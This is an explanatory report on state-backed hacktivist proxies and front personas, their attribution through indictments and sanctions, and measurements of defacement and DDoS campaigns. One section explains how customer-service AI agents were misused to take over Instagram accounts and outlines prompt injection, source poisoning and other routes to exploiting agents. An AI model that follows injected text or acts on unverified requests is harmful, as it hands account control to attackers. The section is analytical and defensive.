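# State-aligned actors and commercial AI agents: proxy hacktivism, hijacked customer service agents, attribution and the duties of platforms

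## State proxies, defacement and AI agents that serve customers

Hacktivism is hacking to promote a political cause. When the word appeared in the mid-1990s, most hacktivists opposed governments. Since then, some governments have funded or steered groups of sympathetic hackers, and some have invented activist groups and run them from inside an intelligence service. Companies, meanwhile, have begun to use AI agents for customer service. These agents are built on language models and can take actions through software tools as well as write text. An agent may reset a password, change a customer's record or answer the public in the company's name. In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's support agent to take over Instagram accounts, some of which then showed pro-Iranian images.

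### Hacktivists, proxies and front personas

A hacktivist is a person or group that attacks computer systems for a political cause. In June 2022, for example, Lithuania banned rail transit of sanctioned goods to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and pro-Russian groups attacked Lithuanian organisations until the two countries settled the matter. *Global Revival of Hacktivism Requires Increased Vigilance from Defenders* (Kapellmann Zafra, Wahlstrom et al., 2024), an analysis from Google's security firm Mandiant, lists this among the campaigns in which the attackers probably acted on their own, taking their cues from the speeches of leaders they support.

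A state proxy is a non-state group that a government directs, funds, encourages or knowingly tolerates. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn is one example. In *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, a December 2025 advisory, the FBI, CISA, the NSA and their foreign partners assess that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, probably helped set up the group in early 2022 and probably paid for its attack tools. They also assess that most pro-Russia groups have no direct government ties.

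The political scientist Tim Maurer sorts proxies into three types by how closely the state controls them, as Weber (2018) explains in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, a review of Maurer's book. In "delegation" the state has effective control, as the United States has over its cyber contractors. In "orchestration" it gives money or logistical help to a group that shares its aims, as Iran has done with students since 2012. In "sanctioning" it ignores activity it could stop, which Maurer considers the usual pattern in the former Soviet Union.

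*Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026), a study of Russia's war on Ukraine by the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that no definition of "cyber proxy" is universally accepted. Its own covers "varying degrees of state direction, sponsorship or alignment". Under that definition, the groups that attacked Lithuania could count as proxies merely because they shared Moscow's aims. The narrower definition suits questions of responsibility better, since shared aims don't show who gave an order or who chose to look away.

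A front persona is an invented activist group that a state agency acts behind, which some investigators call "faketivism". The Justice Department treated Handala Hack as a front persona in March 2026, when it seized web domains that it said Iran's intelligence ministry had used to claim credit for hacks and publish stolen data. Unlike a proxy, a front persona may have no members outside the state. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group, has features of both. The FBI, CISA and NSA assess that a youth-monitoring centre established on behalf of the Kremlin created the group as a covert project. The centre's staff developed the attack software and picked the targets, and the group shared the software with its followers.

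These groups mostly use simple methods. Defacement means replacing the content of someone else's website or account with the attacker's message. In 1996, for example, intruders retitled the US Justice Department's homepage "Department of Injustice". A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic so that its users cannot reach it. NoName057(16) has aimed such attacks at government bodies and companies in NATO countries since March 2022. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to shift what a public believes. Russia, for example, uses networks of fake accounts and fabricated content, which Chatham House says are meant to weaken Ukrainian morale and Western support for Ukraine.

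Hacktivism overlaps with influence operations because a defaced page usually does little lasting damage and its value comes from the people who see it. Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues warn that hacktivist tactics reward groups for exaggerating their impact or inventing attacks. The FBI, CISA and NSA observed that pro-Russia groups regularly present minor incursions as major breaches.

### Why governments use deniable groups

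Chatham House says Russia relies on proxies because they extend the state's reach, let leaders deny involvement, make attacks harder to attribute, and help shield the state and individuals from sanctions. International law also makes proxies attractive. A state is responsible for a private group's conduct when the group acts under its instructions, direction or control, which is hard to prove. Even under the looser test that many lawyers apply in wartime, Chatham House explains, merely financing or equipping hackers would not make the state responsible for what they do. Few rules of international law address non-state actors directly.

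Deniable groups also let states publicize their attacks. An intelligence service that breaks into a network normally wants to stay hidden, so it cannot boast about the attack. A persona can boast on its behalf and give the impression that the cause has popular support. Running several seemingly independent groups at once can multiply the effect. *Modern Approach to Attributing Hacktivist Groups* (Cohen, 2025), a study by the security firm Check Point, found that state bodies often do this, sometimes with dozens of groups. *Beyond Hacktivism*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Iran uses personas when it wants deniability and a wide audience, and its professional hacking units when it needs skilled access to a narrow target.

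A state that works through proxies gives up some control. Maurer argues that states have their own reasons to control proxies tightly, among them the risk that a group escalates a conflict further than its sponsor wants. Sponsors can also lose a group altogether. According to the FBI, CISA and NSA, the administrators of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn were unhappy with the GRU's funding by September 2024, and they joined an administrator of NoName057(16) in founding a new group, Z-Pentest, without GRU involvement.

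Deniability is popular, but it is unclear how much it protects the states that seek it. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* reports experiments in three surveys of Americans, who responded to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. The use of proxies made only a modest difference to their responses. But survey respondents do not set sanctions or order reprisals, and a government that must justify a response in public or in court needs better proof than a suspicious citizen does.

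### How a customer-facing agent works

A customer-facing agent is an AI agent that a company lets the public talk to. In March 2026, Meta began the worldwide rollout of a support assistant that can report scam accounts, manage privacy settings, update profile settings and reset passwords. It typically responds in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). According to Meta's *Customer support* page, the assistant can give users information, guide them through steps or, if they wish, act for them.

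Before an agent serves customers, the company that deploys it (the operator) writes instructions in ordinary language on what the agent is for and what it must refuse. The operator also gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the details it requires. For example, one tool might change the email address on a customer's account, given the account's name and the new address.

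When a customer types a request, the software around the model combines the operator's instructions, the tool list, the conversation so far and any documents it has fetched, and passes them to the model as one text. The model then writes either a reply to the customer or a tool request, which names a tool and fills in the details in a fixed format. Because the model has no direct access to the customer database, ordinary code runs the tool and changes the record, often with the company's own access rights, which cover every account. The code then adds the result to the text, and the model writes a confirmation or requests another tool.

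At some point in this process, the system has to determine whether this person may change this account. The operator can leave that to the model by instructing it to change an address only after the customer has proved who they are. The decision then depends on how the model interprets a conversation that the customer partly writes. Alternatively, the operator can build an authorization check into the tool. This is a rule in ordinary code that determines whether a requester may have an action carried out, regardless of the model's output. For example, it might refuse any change unless the person is logged in to that account or has typed a code sent to the old address.

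Checks enforced in software can fail too. A badly written rule may send the verification code to an address the requester has just supplied, which proves only that the requester can read that mailbox. A strict rule shuts out some of the customers that account recovery is meant to serve, because people who cannot log in may have lost their old mailbox too. That makes recovery the hardest case for an agent, and Meta has already begun to extend its assistant to people who need help logging in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

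Prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It can work because the model receives the operator's words and everyone else's in the same stream. Developers train models to give the operator priority, but training doesn't guarantee this, and researchers run test attacks on agents to measure how often it fails. An attacker can type the injected text into the chat or leave it in a web page, email or product review that the agent will later read.

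Attackers can also misuse an agent without prompt injection. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram* that the hackers in the Instagram case simply asked the chatbot to change the email address on the account. A model can follow its instructions and still carry out a thief's request if nothing verifies who is asking.

### How many companies use such agents

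Official figures cover AI of every kind, so they only roughly indicate how many firms use AI agents to serve customers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Large firms use it far more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 117,000 responses to the same Census Bureau survey, a response rate of around 10%. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50% to 60%.

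The choice of survey affects the estimate even more than the weighting does. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure with one from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which was also weighted by employment and gave 78% for November 2025.

The best recent figure for customer service comes from Salesforce, which sells AI agents. In its *State of Service*, 66% of customer service organisations reported using AI agents, up from 39% a year earlier, and 77% of those with agents used them both internally and with customers. If the two percentages describe the same respondents, about half of the organisations surveyed used agents in both ways. CX Foundation (2026) dates the survey to March and April 2026, with respondents on several continents. Salesforce has an interest in a high figure, and it surveyed only organisations that already run customer service operations, so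 the rate for companies at large is surely lower.

### Four routes to exploiting commercial AI

A state-linked actor can make an AI agent hand over money, personal data or control of an account. A group that wants an audience is more likely to target a well-known account. Defacing a website used to require a break-in or a stolen password, but an agent that can change an account's email address gives attackers another way to publish under the victim's name. Changing the address can also defeat multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, if the attacker can have that proof sent to their own mailbox. The attack depends on the agent having powerful tools and on a missing or faulty authorization check, so the company that deploys the agent can prevent it.

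The attacker can instead make the agent deliver a message. This requires no tools, only a model that will write a slogan or a false announcement in the company's name. Each conversation normally has one reader, so to reach more people the attacker has to circulate a screenshot or find an agent that posts in public. Screenshots suit groups that already advertise their attacks with embellished images. They are also easy to forge, which makes real ones less valuable, since an attacker who only wants the picture does not need the agent.

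An actor can mislead an AI agent without contacting it. Many agents search the web or a collection of documents before they answer, and if an actor fills those sources with fabricated articles, the agents may repeat the claims to everyone who asks a related question. An authorization check does not prevent this, because nobody has requested a forbidden action. Chatham House reports that Russian operations have flooded European websites and social media with untrusted content, and agents that search the open web draw on the same pages as human readers. A planted page can also contain hidden instructions, which makes it a prompt injection attack as well.

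Finally, the actor can use an agent as a worker in their own operation, without hijacking anyone else's. They open an account with an AI company, or download a model and run it privately, and use it to draft and translate posts, maintain personas or write attack code. The FBI, CISA and NSA describe pro-Russia hacktivists as having limited ability and often misunderstanding the industrial processes they try to disrupt. A capable agent could supply some of the missing knowledge, though this is inferred from their limitations, not from documented use. An AI company can monitor its own service for such work, but it can't see what a downloaded model does on someone else's machine.

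### Kinds of evidence

Prosecutors can compel people to hand over records, so indictments and seizure affidavits sometimes name the officers behind a persona, although their contents remain allegations until a court tests them. Monitoring firms measure activity. Graphika's *Keeping Up With The Hacktivists* draws on close to 700 groups followed since 2022, but a count of groups or attacks does not reveal who sponsors them, and Chatham House cautions that public reporting captures only a fraction of incidents. A company that reports an attack can explain how the attacker got in, but it chooses how much detail to release. Experiments measure how often a manipulation works on a particular agent, but they don't show whether any state has tried it. Audits, in which researchers put set questions to public chatbots, show what users are likely to read. Outsiders depend almost entirely on AI companies'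 own reports to learn what state-linked customers ask commercial models to do.

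## Who stood behind the hacktivist names: indictments and official attributions

Anyone can sign a defaced page with an activist name, so the signature alone is weak evidence of who did it. Investigators who obtain server records, payment records or private messages can sometimes learn more. In several cases governments and prosecutors have publicly named the state they hold responsible. The cases differ in how closely that state was tied to the attackers and in how much of their evidence the accusers published.

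### A scale of state involvement

In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. On the two lowest steps a government prohibits attacks from its territory, and either helps to stop them or lacks the means. Above these come five steps on which private attackers do the work:

- Ignored: the government knows about the attack and does nothing.
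- Encouraged: the government urges the attackers on as a matter of policy.
- Shaped: it also gives them some support.
- Coordinated: it suggests operational details to them.
- Ordered: it directs them to attack on its behalf.

The top three steps involve the state's own forces. An attack is "rogue-conducted" when part of those forces acts without approval, "executed" when they act under government control, and "integrated" when they attack together with private proxies.

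Tim Maurer's three types (delegation, orchestration and sanctioning) describe relations between a state and a separate group, so they fit the middle of Healey's scale. They don't cover front personas, which have no separate group behind them. In Healey's terms, an attack claimed by a front persona is a state-executed attack under a false name.

Officials do not use Healey's terms, so the placements in this table are interpretations of what they have alleged.

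| Name | Alleged backer | Official basis | Step on Healey's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLeaks, Guccifer 2.0 | GRU | US indictment, 2018 | Executed |
| CyberCaliphate | GRU | British statement, 2018; French statement, 2025 | Executed |
| CyberBerkut | GRU | British statement, 2018 | Executed |
| Homeland Justice, Handala Hack | Iran's intelligence ministry | US advisory, 2022; US domain seizure, 2026 | Executed |
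| CyberAv3ngers | Iran's Revolutionary Guards | US and Israeli advisory, 2023 | Executed |
| NoName057(16) | Centre created by Russian presidential order | European arrest warrants and US indictment, 2025 | Integrated |
| Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters | Revolutionary Guards, through contractors | US indictment, 2016 | Ordered |
| Cyber Army of Russia Reborn | GRU | US indictment, 2025; EU sanctions, 2026 | Ordered until early 2024, then unclear |
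| Syrian Electronic Army | Syrian government | US charges, 2016, which allege support for the government but no orders from it | Encouraged |
| Iranian Cyber Army | Revolutionary Guards | None | Unknown |

### Front personas

The most detailed public evidence about a front persona comes from the 2016 US election. In July 2018, a grand jury working with special counsel Robert Mueller indicted twelve GRU officers over the theft and publication of Democratic Party documents. The officers allegedly published them through DCLeaks, a website whose operators called themselves American hacktivists, and through Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. According to the indictment, on the afternoon of 15 June 2016 the officers used a Moscow server managed by a GRU unit to search for English phrases such as "some hundred sheets". About two hours later, Guccifer 2.0 published its first post, which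 contained several of those phrases. Prosecutors have not explained how they obtained the search records, and none of the officers has stood trial.

The first official attribution of CyberCaliphate took more than three years, and France's own took ten. On 8 April 2015, attackers posing as Islamic State supporters took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and filled its Facebook page with the group's propaganda, including papers that supposedly identified relatives of French soldiers. Within two months, the security firm FireEye reported that the CyberCaliphate website shared hosting with APT28, a hacking team that researchers link to the GRU. Shared hosting suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, since unrelated customers can rent from the same provider. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed CyberCaliphate as a GRU alias in October 2018, and the French foreign ministry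 blamed the GRU for the TV5Monde sabotage in April 2025.

The British list also included CyberBerkut, which appeared in March 2014 and took its name from a Ukrainian riot police force that the new government had just disbanded. The group presented itself as Ukrainian opposition to that government, and claimed attacks that knocked NATO websites offline that month and German government websites offline in January 2015. The British centre did not publish the intelligence behind its list, so outsiders cannot check the CyberBerkut entry, whereas they can at least read the Mueller indictment.

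Iranian agencies have allegedly posed as local activists in the countries they attack. In July 2022 a group called Homeland Justice disrupted the Albanian government's online services. Its members claimed to be Albanians angry that their country shelters the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. That September the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, identified the attackers as Iranian state actors who had been inside the network for about 14 months before the attack. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

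CyberAv3ngers, which claims to target Israeli technology, defaced the control screens of Israeli-made industrial equipment in November 2023, including at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US and Israeli agencies attributed the persona to hackers affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Guards' cyber command.

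Handala Hack became the most prominent of these names during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026. It presents itself as a pro-Palestinian group, and in March 2026 it claimed a destructive attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company. The domains that the US Justice Department seized that month included Handala's and one for Homeland Justice, which links both names to the same ministry. A judge approves such a seizure after hearing only from the government, and must find probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal trial requires.

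Also in March 2026, the European Union sanctioned three companies and two individuals from China and Iran, as Paganini (2026) reported in *EU sanctions Chinese and Iranian actors over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. The Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad, had among other things compromised a Swedish text-message service. In that attack, in 2023, a group calling itself Anzu Team sent about 15,000 messages calling for revenge on people who had burned the Quran. Sweden's security service and prosecutors described the attack in 2024 and concluded that the group acted for the Revolutionary Guards.

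### Contractors and a youth-monitoring centre

From September 2012, a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed a long series of denial-of-service attacks on American banks, which it said were a protest against an anti-Islamic film on YouTube. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* (2016) charges seven Iranians over attacks on the banks. They worked for ITSec Team and Mersad, two private security companies with clients in the Iranian government, including the Revolutionary Guards. Two of Mersad's founders came from hacker groups known for defacing websites. One defendant allegedly received credit towards his compulsory military service for his part in the attacks.

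The alleged arrangement behind NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group, mixes state employees and volunteers more thoroughly. In October 2018, President Vladimir Putin ordered the creation of the centre behind it, the Center for the Study and Network Monitoring of the Youth Environment, officially to keep the internet safe for young Russians. According to the Justice Department, the centre's employees set up the server network for the group's attack program, DDoSia, while volunteers supplied the computers that ran it.

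European investigators had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. In July 2025 authorities issued seven arrest warrants and published details of five suspects, all Russian citizens. Two of them, Mikhail Burlakov and Maxim Lupin, headed the centre, according to Current Time's *Russia* (2025). Naming the managers is stronger than naming the institution because a court can try them. Operation Eastwood, the accompanying police action, disrupted more than 100 servers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups*. Police forces in 19 countries took part, searched 22 members' premises and arrested two people outside Russia.

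Mandiant's analysts judged that the groups that attacked Lithuania in 2022 probably acted on their own. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, notes that NoName described its Lithuanian attacks as "revenge for Kaliningrad". But if the indictment is right, at least one of the groups that seemed to be responding to leaders' speeches had state employees among its organizers.

On Telegram, NoName presented its attacks as retaliation for whatever a foreign government had most recently done to offend Russia. Recorded Future cites attacks on Danish banks after Denmark supported Ukraine, and on Italian websites after remarks by Italy's president. From those posts alone, a reader could not have told whether NoName was a state project or an independent group.

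### Cyber Army of Russia Reborn

The US case that the GRU backed Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) depends mostly on one person, whom prosecutors have not publicly identified. The indictment in *United States of America v. Victoria Eduardovna Dubranova* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, charges him under the alias "Cyber_1ce_Killer". The grand jury alleges that at least one GRU officer was associated with the alias, that other CARR members believed the man was a Russian government agent, and that some of them called him "Commander".

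According to the indictment, he was involved from the start. In March 2022 he emailed people asking them to promote the group's claims of responsibility. By late April he had created its Instagram account, and he set up its Twitter and YouTube accounts later that year. He told the group's leaders what kinds of victims to choose and paid for subscriptions to denial-of-service attack services. In September 2023 a member passed him a Russian journalist's request for an interview. That same month he supplied the usernames and passwords of 30 Ukrainians and told a member to publish them. In February 2024 he instructed members not to use the paid attack service "until I give the command".

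In March 2024 he withdrew the money. He told a CARR leader that his organisation would no longer fund denial-of-service attacks, because they caused no damage, and that the group should instead help destroy the enemy's information systems. The members kept attacking websites anyway. In October 2024 Dubranova and another defendant were researching ways to raise money for the subscription themselves.

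Many of the most serious intrusions came later. On 1 November 2024, a member allegedly shut off the refrigeration at a meat-packing plant near Los Angeles, spoiling more than two thousand pounds of meat and causing an ammonia leak. The indictment contains no order from Cyber_1ce_Killer for that attack, or for any other after March 2024. It also describes tampering with two Texas water systems in January 2024, while he was still paying, but again contains no specific order from him.

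The Justice Department's announcement summarized the case much more simply, saying the GRU "founded, funded, and directed" the group. That phrase does not appear in the public indictment, in which officials redacted most defendants' names. The acts listed there support "funded" well and "directed" up to early 2024. "Founded" is a reasonable inference from his creating the accounts and publicizing the group. Prosecutors may hold evidence they have not released.

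CARR also had ties to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In December 2023 members received instructions to search for people who had expressed support for the killer of a Russian military blogger, and to pass the names to an "FSB Captain" in the group, who could open criminal cases against those people. According to the indictment, in November 2024 a member coached Dubranova, a Ukrainian, on how to flee to Russia, gave her the contact details of an FSB agent and told her that travel papers were waiting at the Belarusian border.

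Official accounts disagree about what happened next. The FBI, CISA and NSA treat Z-Pentest as a breakaway group without GRU involvement. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, gives the same account. The indictment describes Z-Pentest as another name that CARR members used. In June 2025, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026), Z-Pentest announced a partnership with Sandworm, the GRU's best-known sabotage unit. The announcement is weak evidence of a real partnership, because the group had an obvious interest in sounding important.

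The European Union sanctioned members of CARR in July 2026. The official reasons, drafted by the Council of the European Union (2026) and published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), link one CARR member to GTsST, the GRU centre that researchers call Sandworm, "as a member of CARR". The Council thus inferred the link from membership in the group, which is weaker evidence than a payment or an order. The Council also names Yuliya Pankratova as the founder of Z-Pentest. The US Treasury had sanctioned her two years earlier as CARR's leader.

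The listings were part of the first joint cyber sanctions package from the EU and Britain, The Next Web reported in *The EU has stopped sanctioning Russian hackers and started sanctioning the machine*. The package's main accusation concerned spies working directly for the state. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that the EU and Britain blamed an FSB unit for a decade of espionage and a foiled plot to cut power to 500,000 people.

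### How volunteers were recruited and rewarded

NoName's volunteers needed no hacking skill. They downloaded a program called DDoSia, which sent traffic from their computers to targets the group's leaders had chosen. The group published a daily ranking on Telegram of the volunteers who had launched the most attacks, and it paid those at the top in cryptocurrency. Dubranova allegedly helped produce an animated recruitment video with the message that "anyone can become a volunteer", according to The Kyiv Independent's *How the Kremlin drafted Russia's hackers to attack the West*.

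The volunteers' traffic also gave the organizers cover, because an attack from thousands of private computers in many countries looks like a popular campaign and hides the few people who choose the targets.

CARR recruited through its public Telegram channel, which at times had more than 75,000 followers. In December 2023 it advertised for "specialists in DDoS". The group at times had more than 100 members, and some were minors. One defendant wrote a manual for members who wanted to attack industrial systems, and another sent them training videos. The group also checked its members' loyalty.

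Dubranova managed a paid service that boosted the group's Telegram channel and turned members' recordings of their attacks into videos. After the meat-packing intrusion, the attacker messaged her, and she replied that a video would be ready within 40 minutes. In the video, the group claimed to have spoiled "tons" of meat, but according to the indictment, the loss was a little over one ton. Prosecutors allege that CARR exaggerated to become better known, raise money and attract members.

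Other accounts of recruitment rest on weaker evidence. Mykyta Knysh, a former Ukrainian security service employee, told The Kyiv Independent that the FSB runs courses at Russian universities and offers top marks to students who hack something in the European Union. He was talking about Sector 16, a group that prosecutors also link to the Russian state, but he offered no evidence that readers could check. Police in Spain arrested an Italian author of conspiracy books whom investigators link to more than 40 attacks, The New Voice of Ukraine reported. If the accusation is true, recruiters have found willing helpers well beyond Russian patriots.

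### What became of the prosecutions

Dubranova was the only defendant in the CARR and NoName cases in US custody when the charges became public in December 2025. She faces up to 27 years in prison in the CARR case and up to five in the NoName case. The CARR charges include conspiracy to tamper with public water systems. She pleaded not guilty in both cases. The court scheduled the NoName trial for 3 February 2026 and the CARR trial for 7 April.

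It is unclear whether the two cases have ended, or how. In a November 2026 article, The New Voice of Ukraine still described her as facing more than 30 years in prison and mentioned no trial, verdict or plea. Shortly before the first trial date, The Kyiv Independent had written that she had pleaded guilty in both cases. That contradicts the Justice Department's account and is probably a mistake, since the same article discusses evidence that an upcoming public hearing might reveal.

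Revenskii, the defendant in a related prosecution, allegedly belonged to Sector 16, which broke into oil and gas systems in the United States, Ukraine and other countries. US authorities took him into custody in November 2025 after his arrest in the Dominican Republic, and on 30 April 2026 he reached a plea agreement with prosecutors in California that recommends a reduced sentence, The Kyiv Independent reported. A guilty plea is stronger evidence of what a defendant did than an indictment is. It establishes who sponsored the group only if the facts he admitted identify the sponsor, and a low-ranking member may not know who that was.

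### Sympathizers and unproven backers

The Syrian Electronic Army posted the most famous false message among the cases here. On 23 April 2013, the group tricked Associated Press employees with a fraudulent email, took over the agency's Twitter account and posted: "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Dow Jones index fell by about 145 points, roughly 1%, and recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House denied the report. S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Investors trusted the account, so the attackers could move the market without damaging any computer.

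In March 2016 the US Justice Department charged two Syrians, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar, over the group's attacks. It also charged Dardar and a third man, Peter Romar, over a separate extortion scheme. The charges against Agha and Dardar included a terrorism hoax, for the Associated Press message, and an attempt to cause mutiny, for defacing a US Marine Corps recruitment site with a call to refuse orders. Germany extradited Romar, who pleaded guilty that September. Agha and Dardar remain at large.

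Prosecutors alleged that the group acted in support of President Bashar al-Assad's government, but not that the government ordered the attacks. The extortion suggests that some members also worked for themselves. The Syrian Computer Society, which Assad had once led, registered the group's early website, and Assad praised an "electronic army" in a June 2011 speech. Both facts point to official approval. The evidence supports the label "encouraged" and perhaps "shaped", but unlike in the CARR case, no published document shows an officer choosing targets or paying for tools.

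The Iranian Cyber Army has the weakest attribution of all. In December 2009 it redirected visitors from Twitter to a page with its own name and a green flag, and in January 2010 it did the same to Baidu, China's largest search engine. Both times it changed the records that tell browsers where a website is, so it did not have to break into the company's main servers. Baidu alleged in a lawsuit that the intruder did this by deceiving a support worker at the company that held its records.

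The Twitter attack came six months after Iranian protesters had used the site to publicize a disputed election, which made the government an obvious suspect. Commentators pointed to the Revolutionary Guards, and in 2010 a Guards commander boasted that the force had a cyber army. But no court or government has published proof that the Guards controlled the group behind the attack. The group's name, the motive and the boast are as consistent with patriotic hackers whom the state left alone as with a state operation.

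### Which groups get attributed

In all these cases except the Iranian Cyber Army, somebody named a backer or charged a member, so they are a poor sample of hacktivist groups. According to the FBI, CISA and NSA, most pro-Russia groups have no direct ties to a government, but most of the publicly documented groups allegedly do. Careless groups are also easier to identify. Molfar, a Ukrainian research company that CARR and NoName had attacked, identified many of the two groups' administrators before any indictment because the administrators had posted personal details and photographs in public channels. Suspects are usually arrested only if they leave the country that protects them, as Revenskii did.

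Political interest also affects who is accused. The governments making these accusations are mostly Western, and they accuse their adversaries. Iran blames Israel for Predatory Sparrow, a self-described activist group that disrupted Iranian steel plants in 2022 and a major Iranian bank in 2025. Israel has not acknowledged any role, and no Western government has named a backer. Ukraine has been more open. In February 2022 its digital minister publicly invited volunteers to join an "IT Army" that would attack Russian websites, which is at least "encouraged" on Healey's scale.

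The strength of the accusations varies too. A US grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side and needs only probable cause to indict. Sanctions require no criminal conviction, and an intelligence agency can publish a conclusion without including any evidence. The Justice Department ends its announcement about CARR and NoName by reminding readers that an indictment "is merely an allegation". Most of the alleged officers and organizers are in Russia or Iran, so defence lawyers may never test the evidence against them.

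## How much harm hacktivist campaigns did: counts of defacements and outages

The prosecutions concern a small number of groups and some of their worst attacks. To learn what hacktivists typically do, researchers count attacks in bulk, whoever carried them out. Most of the attacks they find are minor, such as an obscure website showing the attacker's message for a while or a government page loading slowly. Whether that makes the campaigns unimportant is disputed, because a group that wants publicity can get it without damaging any systems.

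### How researchers count attacks

Two papers led by Anh Vu of the University of Cambridge contain some of the most detailed counts. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) measures attacks around Russia's invasion of Ukraine, from January to June 2022. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) applies the same methods to the war between Israel and Hamas, from August 2023 to January 2024. Each study covers about two months before the war began and four months after.

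Both studies rely on attackers' own reports to count defacements. People who deface websites submit proof to public archives to show off. The largest archive, Zone-H, has been online since 2002 and holds more than 15 million reports. An attacker enters a nickname and the address of the defaced page. The archive saves a copy, and its staff or software check the report.

The Ukraine study collected 357,848 reports from five archives. Attackers often submit the same page to several archives to reach more people, so the researchers removed 40,799 duplicates. They rejected another 42,086 reports as invalid or impossible to verify, which left 274,963. They also merged nicknames that differed only by a typing error, and assigned each website to a country using its address and server location.

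This method misses attackers who don't want credit, and a nickname doesn't show who is paying its owner. The researchers also deliberately left out data leaks, phishing, malware and ransomware. They wanted to test whether amateurs with simple tools mattered in the war, and noted that academics can rarely obtain data on state operations.

The researchers counted denial-of-service attacks using decoy servers, known as honeypots. In one common type of attack, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers send much larger replies to the victim, and thousands of these requests can flood the victim with traffic that seems to come from innocent servers. A honeypot imitates a badly configured server, but when an attacker tries to use it, it logs the victim's address and doesn't pass on the flood. In the first half of 2022,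 a worldwide network of about 50 honeypots recorded 1.7 million attacks.

Honeypots don't identify attackers, and they miss attacks that send traffic directly to the victim. Volunteers for NoName057(16), the most prolific pro-Russia group, attack this way using its program DDoSia, so the group could launch many attacks without appearing in the honeypot data.

### Ukraine: a surge that lasted weeks

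On 23 February 2022, Russian websites accounted for 0.60% of the world's defacements. The next day, when Russia invaded Ukraine, they accounted for 14.48%, or 209 websites, and one person defaced 178 of them. Attacks on Ukrainian websites peaked two days later, at 69.

Defacements returned to their earlier level after about two weeks. Denial-of-service attacks rose about a week later than defacements and stayed high for roughly a month. The number of Russian victims peaked at 1,137 on 6 March, and the number of Ukrainian victims at 1,296 on 31 March. Over the six months, the two countries together suffered 5,899 defacements, or 2.15% of the world total. Websites hosted in the United States accounted for about 27%.

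Most of the victims had nothing to do with the war. Attackers typically used ready-made tools to scan addresses ending in .ru or .ua for well-known flaws, then defaced whatever they could get into. On 25 May, one attacker broke into a single server and claimed 764 defacements of Russian sites, more than an eighth of all the defacements in Russia and Ukraine over six months.

The researchers found that about 46% of the messages attackers left contained only a nickname or greetings to friends, and another 21% expressed a mood or gave a favourite motto. Only 286 defacements (4.85%) supported Ukraine and 103 (1.75%) supported Russia. Some attackers defaced websites on the side they favoured. One apologised to President Volodymyr Zelensky for hacking a Ukrainian site and told him that people needed a president like him.

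The researchers interviewed two attackers by text chat to help explain the numbers. One belonged to a Kurdish team that had been among the most active against Russian sites, and the other to a Brazilian team that had attacked Ukrainian ones. Neither had strong views on the war. "I join fast and leave fast", one said. One of them became afraid of arrest after the press reported the attacks. Two people can't represent thousands, and both had reasons to exaggerate their importance, but their accounts fit the rapid decline in the data.

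The study also tested whether volunteers followed orders. Ukraine's volunteer IT Army published lists of Russian targets on Telegram, which named 3,845 domains and internet addresses by the end of June. The archives recorded defacements of only 59 of these, and none on the day the IT Army named them. Denial-of-service attacks matched the lists better. The honeypots recorded attacks on 707 of the 2,291 internet addresses, or about 31%. The true share could be much higher, since the IT Army gave volunteers its own attack programs, and the honeypots would miss any that sent traffic directly.

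Attention to the channel also faded. Instructions for attacking Russia's payment system got 240,000 views in March, but by May and June engagement with new instructions had fallen to about a quarter of that level. The organisers increasingly reposted old targets, apparently because they were running out of new ones.

### Israel and Gaza: fewer attacks, more political messages

Attackers defaced almost no Israeli websites in the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The first defacements followed within hours, and the daily count peaked at nearly 140 on 19 October. Three weeks after the attack, only about five people were still defacing Israeli sites. Over six months, 439 attackers defaced 1,791 Israeli websites, while 18 attackers defaced 25 Palestinian ones.

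| | Russia and Ukraine, 2022 | Israel and Palestine, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Defacements | 4,340 Russian, 1,559 Ukrainian | 1,791 Israeli, 25 Palestinian |
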